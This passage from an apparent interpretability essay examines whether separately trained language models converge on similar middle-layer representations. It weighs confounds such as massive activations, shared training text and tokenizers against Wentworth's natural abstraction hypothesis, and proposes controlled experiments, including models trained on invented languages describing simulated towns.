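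Using the last token avoids the first token's long vector, but other large values can remain. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes massive activations, which occur on very few tokens, from outlier features, which are coordinates that are large for many tokens. It found 10 outlier features in Llama-2 7B and 25 in Llama-2 13B, none at the coordinates of the massive activations. Centring removes the constant part of an outlier feature, but the feature may still vary more from text to text than the other coordinates do.

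According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, while those in Llama-3-8B and a recent OLMo model grow gradually to between 30 and 40. In models with very large middle-layer activations, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance, while models with gradual growth needed hundreds. However, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's vector was very long in Llama-3-8B, so the two studies may have looked at different tokens.

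When one or two directions dominate the variation in the models' activations, a CKA such as the 0.944 that Usama and Chang report for middle layers could mostly reflect how two models vary along those directions. They also computed the overlap between each problem's five nearest neighbours in different models, a measure that no single extreme problem can dominate. Cheng and colleagues' peak is less vulnerable than most to dominant directions because they used last tokens, sequences of equal length and neighbour ranks, but a direction with a very large spread would still influence which texts are neighbours. Recomputing the scores without the top few directions would show how much of the peak depends on them.

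### How far similar training goes

Similar training is not always enough to make models alike. The developers of the Pythia models trained all sizes on the same text, with the same tokenizer and basic design. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared them using CKA. The middle layers of the 6.9-billion-parameter model closely resembled those of the 1-billion- and 1.4-billion-parameter models, but not those of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which is closer in size.

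So either models with nearly everything in common can still end up with different middle layers, or the CKA score reflects something incidental, such as a dominant direction in one of them. Researchers could easily test the second possibility by repeating the comparison with a neighbour-based measure. Until then, this result is a reason to distrust both high and low CKA scores.

Models trained on similar text can also agree in ways that have little to do with concepts. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examined coordinates of the last layer that take extreme values for most inputs. Many different models have these coordinates, which raise the scores of frequent words. When the context doesn't make the next word clear, a frequent word like "the" is a good guess. Any model trained on English can learn this from word frequencies, so separate models reach the same solution.

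Two models can also have a similar amount of structure without having the same structure, just as two maps can both be two-dimensional and show different countries. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), intrinsic dimension peaked at about 19 to 22 in all six models tested, although their vectors had between 768 and 2,048 numbers. The text or the training method might explain this regularity, but it doesn't show that the models share the same structure.

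The Goldfish models of Zhou and colleagues are the best evidence that models can agree without sharing text or vocabulary. But these models had the same design and training objective, and people write about many of the same things in every language.

### From a middle peak to natural abstractions

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis would explain why even such different models agree. Anyone who infers the hypothesis from a middle peak has to accept something like the following steps.

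1. Separately trained models resemble each other most in their middle layers.
2. The resemblance concerns what the texts are about. It doesn't come from text length, word frequency or a few large activations.
3. The models didn't get it from having the same training text, tokenizer or design.
4. It therefore comes from structure in the world that any good enough learner would find.
5. This structure consists of the summaries that Wentworth describes, which keep the information that is relevant far away.

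The location of the peak is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seems, because models that agreed equally well at every depth would support it just as much. A peak in the middle adds support only if the tokens obscure the structure of the world at both ends of the model, which is the first of the four explanations.

Some evidence suggests that the resemblance concerns content. Wu and Khosla found that agreement between models becomes more sensitive to negation in the middle layers, and Zhou and colleagues could replace one country with another by moving a vector between models. But Usama and Chang's models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong. If models resembled each other because they had learned the real structure of a problem, we would expect them to be more alike on problems that most of them got right.

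Nobody has established the third step. Large models are trained on much of the same web text, and many of the comparisons use models from one family with one tokenizer, so the models may agree because of what they share. Similarly, two students who give the same account of a war may have studied the war, or they may have read the same textbook. Even different textbooks wouldn't fully settle the question if their writers had all learned from one another. Lan and colleagues' matching features for months show the difficulty. Months are partly based on the moon and the seasons, but their names and lengths are human conventions, which a model could learn from calendars without representing anything about astronomy.

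The fourth step argues by elimination, so its list of causes must also be complete. Missing causes could include the training objective, since all ordinary decoders learn by predicting the next token, and gradient descent, which may prefer the same simple solutions whatever the text describes. As for the fifth step, the comparisons in this field measure only whether representations match, not whether the matching information is relevant far away.

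The brain is a good test because it learns without a tokenizer and has a very different design from a language model. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of 0.85 between a layer's normalised intrinsic dimension and how well it predicted brain activity. In Pythia-6.9B, dimension and prediction both peaked at layer 13, and the peak in dimension moved to that depth during training. This is better evidence that the high-dimensional layers carry something general than a match between two language models would be. But the model learned from text that people wrote, so it isn't independent of the brain, and the extra dimensions may themselves help the prediction.

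### Controls that would separate the explanations

Most of the confusion comes from comparing models that differ in several ways at once. Researchers could train pairs of small models with the same or different training text, tokenizers and designs, which gives eight kinds of pair. They would measure each pair's agreement at every depth, leaving out the first token, and compare the scores with those from shuffled texts and untrained copies.

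If models differ in their outer layers because of tokens, using different tokenizers should lower agreement there and leave the middle layers nearly unchanged. If similar training text causes the agreement, training on different text should lower agreement in the middle. Splitting one web collection in half wouldn't make the text different enough, because both halves would contain the same facts and many of the same sentences. A better test would be to train one model on novels and another on scientific papers, for example, and test both on subjects that each collection covers.

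One could test the compression account by training the same transformer on the same text with two objectives, next-token prediction and filling in missing words, and comparing agreement among the models trained with each objective. One could also prevent the large activations during training. If agreement still peaks without the dip in entropy, compression isn't the cause of the peak.

Even if agreement survives a change of text, tokenizer, design and objective, it might reflect how people describe the world rather than the world itself. Researchers could test this with artificial text. They could simulate a country with fifty towns and generate millions of reports of journeys between them in each of two invented languages that share no words. They could then move the towns, generate new reports in the same languages with the same word frequencies, and train a separate model on each of the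 four sets of reports. If two models trained on different languages agree more when they share a map than when they don't, and more than two models that share only a language, then the layout of the towns explains their agreement. Scoring every layer would show whether this agreement is highest in the middle.
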